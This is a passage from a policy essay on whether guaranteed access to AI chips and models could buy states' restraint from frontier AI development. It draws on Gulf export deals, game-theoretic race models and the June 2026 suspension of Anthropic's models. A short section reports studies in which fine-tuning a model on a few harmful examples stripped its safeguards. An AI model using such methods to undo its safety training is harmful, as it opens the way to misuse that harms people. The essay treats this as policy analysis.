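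The largest agreements so far are with three Gulf monarchies that have ample money and energy and want to become AI powers. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates agreed to align its national security rules more closely with American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology. It also promised to invest in data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those it was building at home. That November the US Commerce Department authorised sales to two state-backed companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each could buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if it met security and reporting requirements.

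The UAE has since gained much easier terms. On 10 July 2026 the United States stopped requiring licences for AI chips exported to the Emirati government and approved companies (Freifeld 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The approved companies include G42 and American firms operating in the UAE, such as Amazon. The UAE also became the first Arab country in one of the most trusted groups in American export law, according to *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata 2026).

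In the notice, the Commerce Department justified the change by citing decades of co-operation against Iran and its allies, the UAE's help during the American and Israeli strikes that began in February 2026, its trade with the United States, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment there. *US to ‘significantly upgrade’ UAE’s export status in recognition of defence partnership* (Combs, 2026) likewise presents the change as recognition of a military partner. None of these reasons concerns restraint in AI. The UAE was already training its own models, including the Falcon series, and the United States eased the rules without asking it to stop.

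Some of the hardware in Saudi Arabia is running. At the end of August 2026, AMD, Cisco and Humain announced that a system built on AMD's MI355X chips was serving customers in the kingdom and abroad, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). The companies had an interest in saying so, but a system with customers is better evidence of access than a signed agreement.

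Humain then expanded its deal with Nvidia by 84 megawatts in October. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of those megawatts are for an unnamed American customer, so more than half of the added Saudi capacity would serve an American company. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling and other overhead, the expansion could power about 60,000 H100s, or fewer of the newer chips, which each draw more electricity.

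Qatar's agreement, announced on 23 November 2026, gives the clearest quantities. Its official name refers to "Super Intelligence", the U.S. administration's term for AI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) says that the United States will authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar.

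Under the 2025 rule, Qatar's national limit would have been about 50,000 H100s, or about 100,000 with government assurances. The chips it can buy now are faster than H100s. The old limit is a fairer comparison for QAI's share of these chips than for the rest, because the rule gave approved data-centre operators separate allowances.

The Commerce Department lists terms on physical security, remote access and customer checks, and says that earlier deals in the region contain similar ones. American officials will monitor compliance. These conditions should make it harder for a Chinese company to smuggle the chips or rent them under a false name, but they do not address what Qatar trains. A hundred thousand H100s could reach 10^26 FLOP in about a month, and QAI could presumably do it sooner with newer chips.

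Because American companies will run two-thirds of the chips bound for Qatar, the United States will keep some control there without needing a promise from the Qatari government. These companies must obey American law wherever they operate, so Washington could later forbid them to rent out computing for frontier training. It would have no such direct control over QAI's own chips once they were installed.

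### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led group of countries that aims to secure the supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to finished chips. Fifteen countries signed its declaration between December 2025 and June 2026, according to *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026), an essay in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune by Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser. Taiwan endorsed the principles separately. Israel and Qatar, which have no diplomatic relations, joined within 48 hours of each other in January 2026.

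Among the group's members, Qatar brings capital and energy, Israel designs chips, and the Philippines assembles electronics. In return, members get a part in joint projects, such as a semiconductor plant planned in Israel, and closer ties to American technology. In August 2026 the State Department added a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies (PYMNTS, *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*, 2026).

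The group aims to make AI production more secure, and a member that trained a frontier model would contribute to that aim. Members do give up some freedom to change suppliers. Fedasiuk counts this as an advantage, because a country that builds on American chips, cloud services and models would face "switching costs that persist for decades". A buyer might see the same costs as a reason for caution.

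Pax Silica slightly resembles the jointly owned enrichment plants, in that several countries contribute to a product that none of them makes alone. But each owner in Urenco and Eurodif had a defined share of the output, whereas supplying minerals or money to Pax Silica does not entitle a country to a certain number of chips.

### China's offer

China presents its AI policy as an offer to share. On 26 July 2025 Premier Li Qiang released a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The plan calls for international co-operation, shared technology and common rules. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) see the organisation as a way for Beijing to write those rules and spread technology to its allies. Their essay opposes any AI arms control with China, and they disclose that an AI model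 largely wrote this part, so it is weak evidence of China's motives. They were still calling the organisation a "bid" a year after it was proposed.

Chinese developers already provide AI models to other countries with few conditions. In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model under a licence that lets anyone use, alter and sell it. Within weeks, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Tencent and Huawei had built the model into their services. A foreign ministry or company that downloads the model makes no promises about security, re-export or its own research, and DeepSeek could not enforce such promises if it did.

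Published weights therefore weaken the bargaining position of every other supplier of models. But a government still needs chips to run the models it downloads, so the American agreements remain valuable mainly for the access to chips they provide.

### The United Nations

The United Nations has offered developing countries less than either government. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution, proposed by China, that encourages countries to help each other build AI skills and infrastructure. The resolution is not binding and committed no money. Two months later an advisory body appointed by the Secretary-General recommended a global fund, financed by voluntary contributions, that would give poorer countries computing power, models and training. Neither document makes help conditional on countries limiting their own AI development.

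A fund of this kind would have to be much larger than its nuclear counterpart to make a comparable difference. The IAEA seeks about €90 million each year for its technical co-operation fund. At the prices MIRI used in 2025, that would buy roughly 3,000 H100s, or 1 per cent of the number of chips that Qatar alone may now import.

### The strongest models

Governments set the terms for exporting chips, but companies mostly decide who may use their models. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company did not put the model on general sale. Dodge and Hochberg write that it created a privileged class of defenders who could use the model first.

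Anthropic still separates its users in this way. In November 2026 it released one underlying model under two names, as it explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Eligibility depends on the applicant's field of work, so a hospital research institute abroad may have a better claim to Mythos than the ministry that funds it. If their government renounced frontier development, that would not improve either applicant's chances.

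Selective access of this kind would make a treaty's promise of "frontier models" ambiguous. A supplier could give a recipient state Fable and truthfully say it had provided the most capable model available, while withholding the abilities the state's security agencies most wanted. The drafters would have to specify whether the guarantee covers a model with its safeguards, without them, or only for approved users.

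American providers generally forbid customers to use a model's answers to train a competing model. Millions of users have therefore accepted a limit on AI development in exchange for access. But the ban covers only one method of building a competitor, and a customer that breaks it usually risks little more than losing its account. Dodge and Hochberg cite reports that Chinese customers kept using OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud after OpenAI had closed its own service to them.

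### Why suppliers have not asked for more

The Gulf agreements include many of the conditions that the Nuclear Suppliers Group sets for buyers, such as monitoring and physical security. But nuclear buyers also promise not to make explosives, and the chip agreements contain no equivalent promise. The 2025 rule came closest to requiring one, but it would have applied only to companies that wanted large allowances, and the United States withdrew it before it took effect.

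American officials want to outsell China and keep chips from reaching it, and a buyer can help with both while training whatever models it likes. Asking the buyer to renounce frontier development might lose the sale. Most nuclear suppliers, by contrast, shared an interest in preventing new weapons programmes. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*, says Gulf states have placed a huge bet on Nvidia, so the United States could probably ask for more than it does.

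It would be harder to ask the UAE for restraint later, because the country can already import advanced chips without a licence and train its own models. A treaty that offered access in return for restraint would have to provide something better, or the United States would first have to withdraw the access it has already granted.

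## Does sharing AI capability defeat the aim of nonproliferation?

Even if a supplier asked for restraint and a recipient promised not to train frontier models, the models, chips and skills it received in return might bring it closer to training a frontier model, much as a Canadian reactor brought India closer to a bomb. Whether this would defeat the bargain depends partly on what the bargain is for, and people who want AI nonproliferation usually have at least three aims.

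AI nonproliferation can have three aims. One is to keep more states from training frontier models, since every new developer is another place where training could go wrong or someone could steal the model. Another is to keep dangerous capabilities, such as help with making a nerve agent, away from people who would use them. The third is to slow the race between developers, so that they have time to check one model before starting on a stronger one.

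For nuclear weapons these aims largely coincided, because a state without weapons-grade material could not build a bomb, pass one to anybody or join an arms race. In AI, the same offer can serve one aim and harm another:

| Kind of access | Fewer states training frontier models | Dangerous capabilities kept from users | A slower race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored use of a hosted frontier model | Helps, by giving states less reason to build one | Mixed: more users, but the provider can block requests | Harms, if the recipient uses it for AI research |
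| Weights of a frontier model | Mixed: less reason to build one, but a better starting point | Harms, because users can remove the safeguards | Harms, if a rival improves on the model |
| Chips on the recipient's soil | Harms, because they can train models as well as run them | Depends on the models they run | Harms, if the recipient is near the frontier |
| Know-how for testing models | Little effect | Helps | Uncertain |

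Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with basic digital infrastructure and with applications for fields like health and farming. These score well on all three aims, but they are a small reward for a state that could otherwise have trained a frontier model.

### No counterpart to weapons-grade uranium

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons why a nuclear-style bargain would fail. AI is useful almost everywhere, while nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI also requires no scarce ingredient, like plutonium or enriched uranium, that suppliers could withhold. Its strategic value rises gradually, whereas even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position.

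Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, add that no "narrow capability" separates a peaceful AI system from a harmful one. In nuclear energy, by contrast, they consider enrichment to bomb grade and the reprocessing of plutonium unique to bomb-making. This overstates the separation between civilian and military nuclear work. Japan reprocesses fuel for civilian use, and uranium for an ordinary reactor has already had about two-thirds of the enrichment work that a bomb requires.

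The NPT's inspectors can rely on a physical threshold because the physics of a bomb does not change from year to year. A FLOP limit for AI would be a negotiated number, and it would need regular revision as better training methods reduced the compute needed to reach a given capability.

The critics disagree about how well governments can control chips. Klyman and Piliero think governments can control who builds the most advanced models, because few countries make the necessary chips, but they doubt that anyone can control a model's spread after its release. The AI Frontiers essay is pessimistic about controlling chips as well, citing smuggling into China and the likelihood that Chinese manufacturers will eventually catch up.

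By December 2025, the US Justice Department had broken up a network that, according to Gomes, had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips in about eight months. At the price MIRI assumed for an H100, that is roughly 5,000 chips. If each performed 4 × 10^14 operations a second, they would reach MIRI's training limit of 10^24 FLOP in six days but would need more than a year and a half to reach 10^26. Smuggling on this scale could therefore defeat a treaty with a low limit, but a state that wanted to train at the frontier would need far more chips.

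Because the value of AI rises gradually with capability, a state just below the frontier has most of the capability that worries a supplier, so holding it there achieves less than keeping a state one step short of a bomb. But the state also has most of the economic benefit, so it gives up less by agreeing to stay there.

### The same model in good and bad hands

Klyman and Piliero give the example of a dual-use model that helps chemists design drugs but could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but users can often undo that training. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment by Qi and others in which fine-tuning a model on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20 through OpenAI's own service, compromised its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute found in 2025 that a few dozen examples could do this within minutes.

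Sharing weights means sharing whatever harmful abilities the model has. Hosted access is safer because the provider can refuse requests. But the cheap attack in the 2024 experiment also worked on a hosted model, because OpenAI let customers fine-tune it. A supplier that promised fine-tuning would therefore have to check every model that customers fine-tuned.

A recipient could also accept help for several years and then leave the agreement. Expulsion from a scheme like O'Keefe's would stop new deliveries, but the state would keep what it had already received.

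How much it matters that a departing state keeps the chips and models it received depends on whether the aim is to limit frontier development or the spread of dangerous capabilities. Chips and models fall behind quickly, so they become less useful for frontier development each year. Dangerous capabilities last longer, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen today will still be able to in ten years, though better defences may have made that pathogen less dangerous by then.

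### A hosted model that does AI research

Even monitored use of a hosted model, which looks like the safest thing to share, becomes less safe as models get better at AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents, which are models that carry out multi-step work on their own, complete research tasks unaided. In October 2026 they completed an estimated 46 per cent of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March.

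The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. This is awkward for a supplier because a state with plenty of chips but few experienced engineers would struggle to notice when a large training run was going wrong, and the agents already do this kind of work well.

A hosted model that can do such work is also a form of technical assistance. An AI version of Article IV would therefore promise a recipient a service that provides the outside help with frontier development that an AI version of Article II would forbid it to accept. Supplying a country with electricity from a neighbour's nuclear power station doesn't raise this problem, because the electricity doesn't help the country design a reactor.

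For now the help has limits. OpenAI's agents worked with the company's own code and chips, and its researchers chose which tasks to give them. A recipient with few chips could not run the experiments the agents proposed. Heavy use is also expensive. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some used up to $23,000. At the median rate, 500 researchers working 250 days a year would use $300 million worth. A supplier could offer enough for schools and ministries without giving any one group of users nearly that much.

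Banning AI research by subject would be harder. Much of the code for training a language model resembles code for other large computing jobs, such as weather forecasting, and a recipient could split a project into innocent-looking pieces. The success rate doubled in seven months, so recipients guaranteed access to future frontier models would also get a better AI researcher with each release.

### How help can draw a trailing state into a race

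Several writers have used game theory to study how help affects a race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing to be the first to use a powerful and risky technology. Each state's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3. In every round, each state has some chance of moving up a level and chooses whether to wait or deploy the technology. A state that deploys can use the most capable version it knows how to build or a weaker version that it understands better.

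A deployment can win the race, fail harmlessly or cause a disaster that hurts both states. More capable versions are more likely to win, but a version at the limit of a state's knowledge is also more likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can use it without risk.

The winner scores 0, the loser scores −*e*, and both score −1 if there is a disaster. The number *e* measures enmity, meaning how bad it would be to lose to this particular rival. It lies between 0 and 1, so losing is always better than a disaster.

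The trailing state's decision becomes a short calculation if one assumes, more simply than the full model does, that it will certainly lose if it waits. Let *p* be its chance of winning if it deploys now, and *d* the chance that it causes a disaster:

Score if it waits = −*e*

Score if it deploys = −*d* − (1 − *p* − *d*)*e*

It deploys if (*p* + *d*)*e* is greater than *d*. The numbers below are invented for illustration, with a 10 per cent chance of disaster in each case:

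| Trailing state | Enmity (*e*) | Chance of winning (*p*) | Score if it waits | Score if it deploys | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before it gets help | 0.5 | 5% | −0.50 | −0.525 | Waits |
| After it gets help | 0.5 | 30% | −0.50 | −0.40 | Deploys |
| After help, with a friendlier rival | 0.2 | 30% | −0.20 | −0.22 | Waits |

In the first case the state is too far behind for gambling to be worthwhile. Help gives it a realistic chance of winning, so it gambles, and both states face a 10 per cent chance of disaster that they did not face before. The leader may respond by taking more risk, to end the race before its rival causes an accident. The same help changes nothing if the rival is friendlier.

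Giving a state more help with AI can sometimes reduce the danger. When enmity is high, a capable state that is slightly behind may be more reckless than one that has caught up, because the latter can get the same performance from a version it understands better. When enmity is moderate, it is safer for the trailing state to stay behind, because it starts to deploy only after it draws level. Partial help to a hostile state that already has some ability is therefore the most likely to cause trouble.

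Help with safety can also backfire. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, with fairly low enmity, both states hold back from using their most capable AI when its risk of disaster is above about 20 per cent, and both use it when the risk is below about 17 per cent. A safety technique that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, though larger improvements would reduce the danger again. This is a reason for caution about sharing small safety advances between rivals, but hardly a reason to withhold testing methods from a state that has no frontier programme.

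*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were ahead were less likely to choose unsafe development, while those who were behind had stronger incentives to take risks. How people play a game is weak evidence of what governments would do, but the result fits the model's picture of a frustrated runner-up.

Sharing can also shorten how long a leader can pause to check its work. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that closes a fixed fraction of its gap with the leader each month as knowledge spreads. In a simplified example, the follower is six units behind and gains one unit a month through its own work. If no knowledge spread, the leader could pause for six months before the follower caught up. If the spread of knowledge also closed the gap at a rate of 10 per cent a month, the leader could pause for 4.7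 months, and at 30 per cent for only 3.4. Sharing weights or training methods with a competitor would raise that rate.

### Sharing without closing the gap

A leader can share technology and still keep its lead. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Stafford and Trager model a bargain based on the NPT, in which the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one, and the trailing state does no research of its own. If either side breaks the deal, the race resumes. While the deal holds, the leader is certain to reach the most powerful technology first, and the trailing state gains a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. There are also fewer accidents, because only one state is experimenting.

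The bargain sometimes works only when the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large. In one example, both sides co-operate when the trailing state is two discoveries behind. If it is only one behind, it would rather race, because it might win. If it is three or more behind, the leader would rather stop sharing, because it no longer worries about its rival.

If ordinary advances are valuable enough, there is no gap between the two states at which both would co-operate. This is a serious limitation for AI, because states want it in large part for its everyday uses. The model also includes only two states and treats knowledge as countable units. As a practical substitute for these units, Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could share everything it had learned up to a certain date.

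They find that sharing technology can work where paying the trailing state cannot. Under a cash deal, the gap between the two states keeps growing until the leader has no reason to keep paying, and a trailing state that foresees this will refuse the deal. Access to a hosted model is like cash in this respect, because the recipient can use the model without learning how it works. Sharing knowledge keeps the recipient able to race, which makes the leader more likely to keep its word but also makes the recipient more dangerous if the deal collapses.

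### Would access weaken the motive for a national programme?

The simplest argument for sharing is that a state with good, affordable access to AI has less reason to spend billions on a frontier programme. It could also lose that access if it starts one, just as Taiwan risked losing the American fuel for its nuclear power stations if it pursued a weapons programme.

Gomes also argues that people who cannot get AI through official channels may turn to smugglers, providers in less regulated countries, or tools that their employers forbid. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders that Gomes cites, 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. An access guarantee could keep more of this use where a provider can see it. But the survey covers workplaces, not governments, and easy access to permitted tools would not stop someone who wanted to avoid monitoring.

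Some organisations build AI models at home less for access than for control, which a subscription to a foreign model would not give them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that provided them. A Swiss public consortium has trained a national model and published its weights, data and code.

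An access guarantee can leave projects like these in place, since neither has to be at the frontier to be useful. But it has to persuade a government that it can do without the world's most capable model. That should be easy if the state mainly wants better public services, and much harder if it wants military advantage or prestige. Access to American chips has not removed the UAE's motive for developing frontier AI, though no one has tested how the country would respond to an offer of guaranteed access in return for giving up that development.

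### What open weights change

Supporters of sharing can also argue that much of what a supplier might withhold is already free to download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates how long open models take to match closed models' scores. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. In September, Mozilla estimated a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

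Sharing the weights of a six-month-old model therefore adds little to what anyone can already get. The argument is weaker for models less than three months old, and for abilities that general benchmark scores do not capture. An open model could match a closed one's average benchmark score and still be much worse at finding security flaws. The argument does not apply to chips, because they cannot be downloaded as open weights can.

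Sharing a model that is already widely available is harmless, but a recipient has little reason to accept limits in return for a model it can get anyway. Dennis and colleagues similarly worry that sharing programmes may be redundant if AI spreads quickly through the market.

The value of a three-month lead depends on how the model is used. Mozilla's figures imply that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every five and a half months. At that pace, a model 93 days ahead can handle tasks about 1.5 times as long. A tax office would rarely notice the difference, and Mozilla finds that either an open or a closed model will do for tasks under eight hours. A cyber-defence agency might care a great deal, because an attacker could be using the newer model.

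For most states, chips or subsidised use would therefore be worth more than the model itself. Dennis and colleagues estimate that moderate use of an advanced model cost about $18 a month in early 2025, roughly 9 per cent of monthly GDP per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. But this advantage is shrinking as models become cheaper to run. Gomes reports that the cost of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

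Free weights also remain available only if developers keep publishing them. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A treaty meant to keep dangerous capabilities from users would probably have to restrict publication of the strongest weights. Guaranteed access could then compensate states that had relied on free downloads. So although open weights make a promise of models nearly worthless as an inducement today, the promise would regain its value under the kind of treaty it is meant to support.

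### The critics' alternatives

The critics of the nuclear comparison mostly want to regulate how people use AI, and care less about who has it. The AI Frontiers essay recommends standards bodies like the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common rules for technology that many countries have. Klyman and Piliero propose that the United States and China agree to limit the use of AI in influence operations, and that companies be required to assess the risks of advanced models before releasing them. They also suggest adapting the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea so that governments would warn each other before large training runs.

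The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* objects to the effort the nuclear approach requires. Enforcing nonproliferation has taken a treaty, an international agency, continuing investment and decades of diplomacy, and the strikes on Iran show that it can also involve force.

Rules on use are better suited to the spread of AI, but they do less to keep states from training frontier models or to slow a race to build them. A government could follow every standard on safe deployment and still rush to build the world's strongest model.

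Hatz and a co-author propose a middle course, "if-then commitments", under which developers could continue unless tests found a capability that the parties had agreed in advance was dangerous. They would then have to strengthen safeguards or halt. A supplier could apply the same triggers to sharing, offering weights freely below a certain level of capability and only monitored use above it. AI has no equivalent of the line that defines weapons-grade material, and this would provide one based on what a model can do, which is closer to what people fear than a count of FLOP.

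Hatz and a co-author acknowledge that reliably verifying the safety of advanced AI is currently very hard, and that competition makes it difficult for leaders to commit to caution. A test can miss an ability that someone later brings out by fine-tuning, and a supplier that has already handed over the weights cannot correct the mistake.

Hatz's review argues that the nuclear comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it offers concepts for thinking about rivalry, warns of failures and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. That is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it doesn't show that an Article IV for AI would work.

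The review also describes more practical answers. Baker, who studied how states verify nuclear arms control, thinks AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if inspectors focused on chips. Sastry and others compare chips to uranium as a control point, but acknowledge that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and that released model weights have no direct nuclear parallel. Emery-Xu and others propose an "NPT+", which would let a limited number of states have advanced AI and combine shared benefits with rules on use.

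Boudreaux and others argue that the NPT became possible only after the United States and the Soviet Union were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more states from getting the bomb. They think a comparable AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share some view of what a stable balance would be. If they are right, the main obstacle at present is political, and a better definition of weapons-grade AI would not remove it.

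### Which recipients, and which kind of access?

The case for sharing is strong when a state has few chips and no frontier programme. Hosted models, applications and older weights would leave it far from the frontier, and its citizens could download models of similar strength anyway. The main danger is misuse, which the supplier can limit by keeping its newest models on its own computers. But such a state is unlikely to train a frontier model even without a deal, so its promise not to do so is worth little to the supplier.

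A rich state with large data centres is a harder case. It could combine imported chips, an open model and hosted agents into a frontier programme, so the critics' worry about technical assistance applies to it most directly. Its promise to forgo frontier development would also be worth having. A supplier would do better to offer it computing and models hosted elsewhere than to ship it more chips, unless the treaty limited training and let inspectors verify the limit on site.

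Guaranteeing access to a close rival would probably do more harm than good on its own. The help might give the rival a reason to gamble, and the rival would be unlikely to stop its own research in return for a slightly older model. A deal between the two leading states would need to limit both and include inspections. Shared access could at most make those limits easier to accept.

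## Why would a state rely on a promise of access that can be withdrawn?

A supplier takes the least risk when its models and chips stay in its own data centres, because it can then cut off a recipient that cheats, but this also lets it cut off a recipient that has kept every promise. A state with its own AI programme could cope with losing access, but a state that gave up its programme in return for access would have little to fall back on. It would therefore be reluctant to depend on access under the terms that make a supplier willing to share.

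In June 2026, governments saw how quickly access could end. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most advanced models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, and the company complied by switching both models off for every customer.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It considered the problem minor, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. The directive was the first known American use of export controls of this kind, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

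Foreign customers lost access regardless of how they had used the models. Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given Mythos to selected organisations, some in health care, power and water, in more than 15 countries so that they could look for weaknesses in their own systems.

The restrictions lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic's other models kept working throughout. The US government lifted the order on 30 June (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

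### How a promise weakens after signing

Putting the promise in a treaty would be only a partial solution, because the two sides' positions change after they sign. Economists call this the hold-up problem. One party makes an investment that pays off only if the relationship continues, and the other exploits this in later bargaining (*Conditional Recall*, 2025).

Under an access guarantee, the recipient's investment is its restraint. It lets its frontier team go, and the engineers take jobs abroad. Its ministries and companies build their software around the supplier's models. Meanwhile the supplier keeps training. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts the American lead over China at about seven months, and China is trying hard to catch up. A state that had stopped trying would fall further behind every month. If the supplier came back with new terms five years later,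 the recipient's alternative would be much worse than on the day it signed. (A treaty like MIRI's would reduce this problem, because the supplier would have to stop training larger models too.)

Suppose a state receives access worth 100 a year and gives up 50 in concessions, for a net gain of 50. Its own programme would have been worth 40 a year, so it signs. After five years of restraint, restarting the programme would be worth only 10 a year. The supplier can now demand almost 90 in concessions, and the state will still stay in the deal. If it does, the state will be about 30 a year worse off than if it had never signed, which will cancel its earlier gain of 10 a year in less than two years. A government that foresees this may refuse a deal that could have benefited both sides.

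The supplier has reasons not to withdraw access. It may want the recipient's market or its vote at the United Nations, and other governments will notice if it breaks its promise. In Stafford and Trager's model of technology sharing, the leading state is also more likely to keep its promise if the trailing state could start racing again.

All of these reasons depend on the supplier having something to lose, as do the usual tools for making promises credible, such as a good track record, outside inspectors and penalties agreed in advance. They could all fail together if AI gave one state a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large that no one could punish it for breaking its word. Such a state might have new weapons, enormous wealth and a defence against nuclear missiles. If other governments expect this, they have reason to distrust the promise now, even if the leading state means to keep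 it.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could credibly commit to respecting other countries' sovereignty if its AI systems gave it the power to violate that sovereignty. It leaves open whether an agreement among several countries could bind the leading country more tightly than a promise it made alone.

A seven-month lead is far from a decisive advantage, and the United States still needs Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands to make its chips. But AI already does a growing share of AI research, so the lead could widen faster than governments could renegotiate a treaty. This risk matters most for a country like China, which can punish the United States for breaking a promise today but might lose that ability. It matters less for a small state, which could never do much to punish the United States.

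### Access as a means of pressure

A supplier can also profit from a recipient's dependence without ending access. Dennis and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. A leading state could restrict trade in technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offer to relax the restrictions in return for an agreement that mainly preserves its lead. Or a supplier could begin sharing on good terms, wait until the recipient's economy and public services relied on its models, and then threaten to withdraw them.

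They also warn about conditions that keep a recipient from becoming independent, such as a requirement to use only the provider's cloud or a ban on developing competing models. An access guarantee would include a version of that ban, because the recipient agrees to forgo frontier development in return for access.

It would be difficult to remove the risk of coercion while keeping the bargain enforceable. Taiwan gave up its nuclear weapons programme partly because the United States controlled the fuel for its power stations, and supporters of nonproliferation count that as a success. A supplier that could stop a recipient from training a frontier model by threatening to cut off its access could use the same threat to win a trade dispute. A treaty can list the permitted reasons for a cut-off, but the supplier would still be physically able to cut off access for other reasons.

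Recipients also have reason to doubt that they would get all the help they were promised. Dennis and colleagues point to the long-standing United Nations target for rich countries to give 0.7 per cent of national income in aid, which only a handful have met.

### Why governments want AI of their own

The June cut-off came three days before G7 leaders began meeting in Evian, France. On his way there, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI" and that the cut-off showed a need to "build out and diversify", according to the Associated Press' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). Canada had announced a plan that month to help middle powers develop an alternative to the biggest AI companies. The European Commission had announced its own plans to boost European AI, and France had started moving its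 civil servants from Zoom and Microsoft Teams to a French video system.

European officials had long feared that Washington could disable American technology they relied on. *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) quotes Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, as saying, "Europe must be able to act on its own terms." The order arrived just as the European Union was preparing to join the American-led Pax Silica, so even governments moving closer to the United States got no exemption.

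Most of these governments want better access as well as more independence. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reports that Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, hoped for close co-ordination with Washington because the technology "should be available for all countries", and also said that Europe needed to catch up. At the summit, leaders discussed giving "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, access to American frontier models. That would resemble an access guarantee, except that partners would receive access in return for aligning with Washington, not for restraining their AI development. It is also unclear what would happen to a partner that Washington stopped trusting.

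Spending on national AI does not necessarily reduce the dependence. *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors* (Chang, 2026) describes a Stanford report on the "sovereign AI" packages that Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI sell to governments. Buyers gain more control over where the computers are and whose law applies, but not over the underlying technology.

Most countries cannot be fully independent in AI. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) puts the American share of global AI computing capacity at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at 5. It concludes that mid-sized economies probably cannot develop frontier AI alone, and that states without frontier models or the hardware to train them must choose between "dependency and weakness". An access guarantee would appeal to such states if it made the dependency safer.

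### What could make the promise more reliable?

Writers on AI agreements have suggested that states could accept restraints in stages. Most of the other remedies below are extrapolated from the nuclear record and are untested for AI.

A recipient could buy from several suppliers, so that one could replace another, as France replaced the United States in supplying India's Tarapur power station. If each of two suppliers has a 10 per cent chance of cutting off a recipient in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance that both will do so is 1 per cent. Two American companies would not give this protection, because one government can order both to stop. The recipient would probably need a Chinese company as its second supplier, or would have to download an open model. Having several suppliers also makes the bargain harder to enforce, because a state that broke its promise could switch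 to another. The suppliers could prevent this by all agreeing to refuse such a state, but they would then no longer be independent.

A reserve of computing power in a third country could be modeled on the nuclear fuel bank in Kazakhstan. It would serve a recipient whose supplier had cut it off for a reason other than a breach. The $150 million that donors initially pledged to the fuel bank would buy about 4,800 H100s at 2025 prices. Stored uranium remains usable for decades, but the chips would need replacing every few years and would be useless without a model to run. The host country would also have to withstand pressure from the supplier, which might claim authority over the chips through its export rules. Like the fuel bank, the reserve would not help states that are not in good standing.

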